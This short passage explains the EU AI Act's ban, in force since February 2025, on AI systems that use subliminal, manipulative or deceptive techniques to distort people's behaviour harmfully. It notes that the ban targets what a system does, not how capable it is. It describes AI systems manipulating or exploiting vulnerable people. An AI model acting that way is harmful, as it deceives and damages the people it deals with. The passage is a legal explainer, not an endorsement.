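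Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to what a system does, so a company can break it with a weak model that exploits vulnerable customers. The developer of a very persuasive model that nobody misuses doesn't break the ban, but would still have to assess under the code what the model could do.
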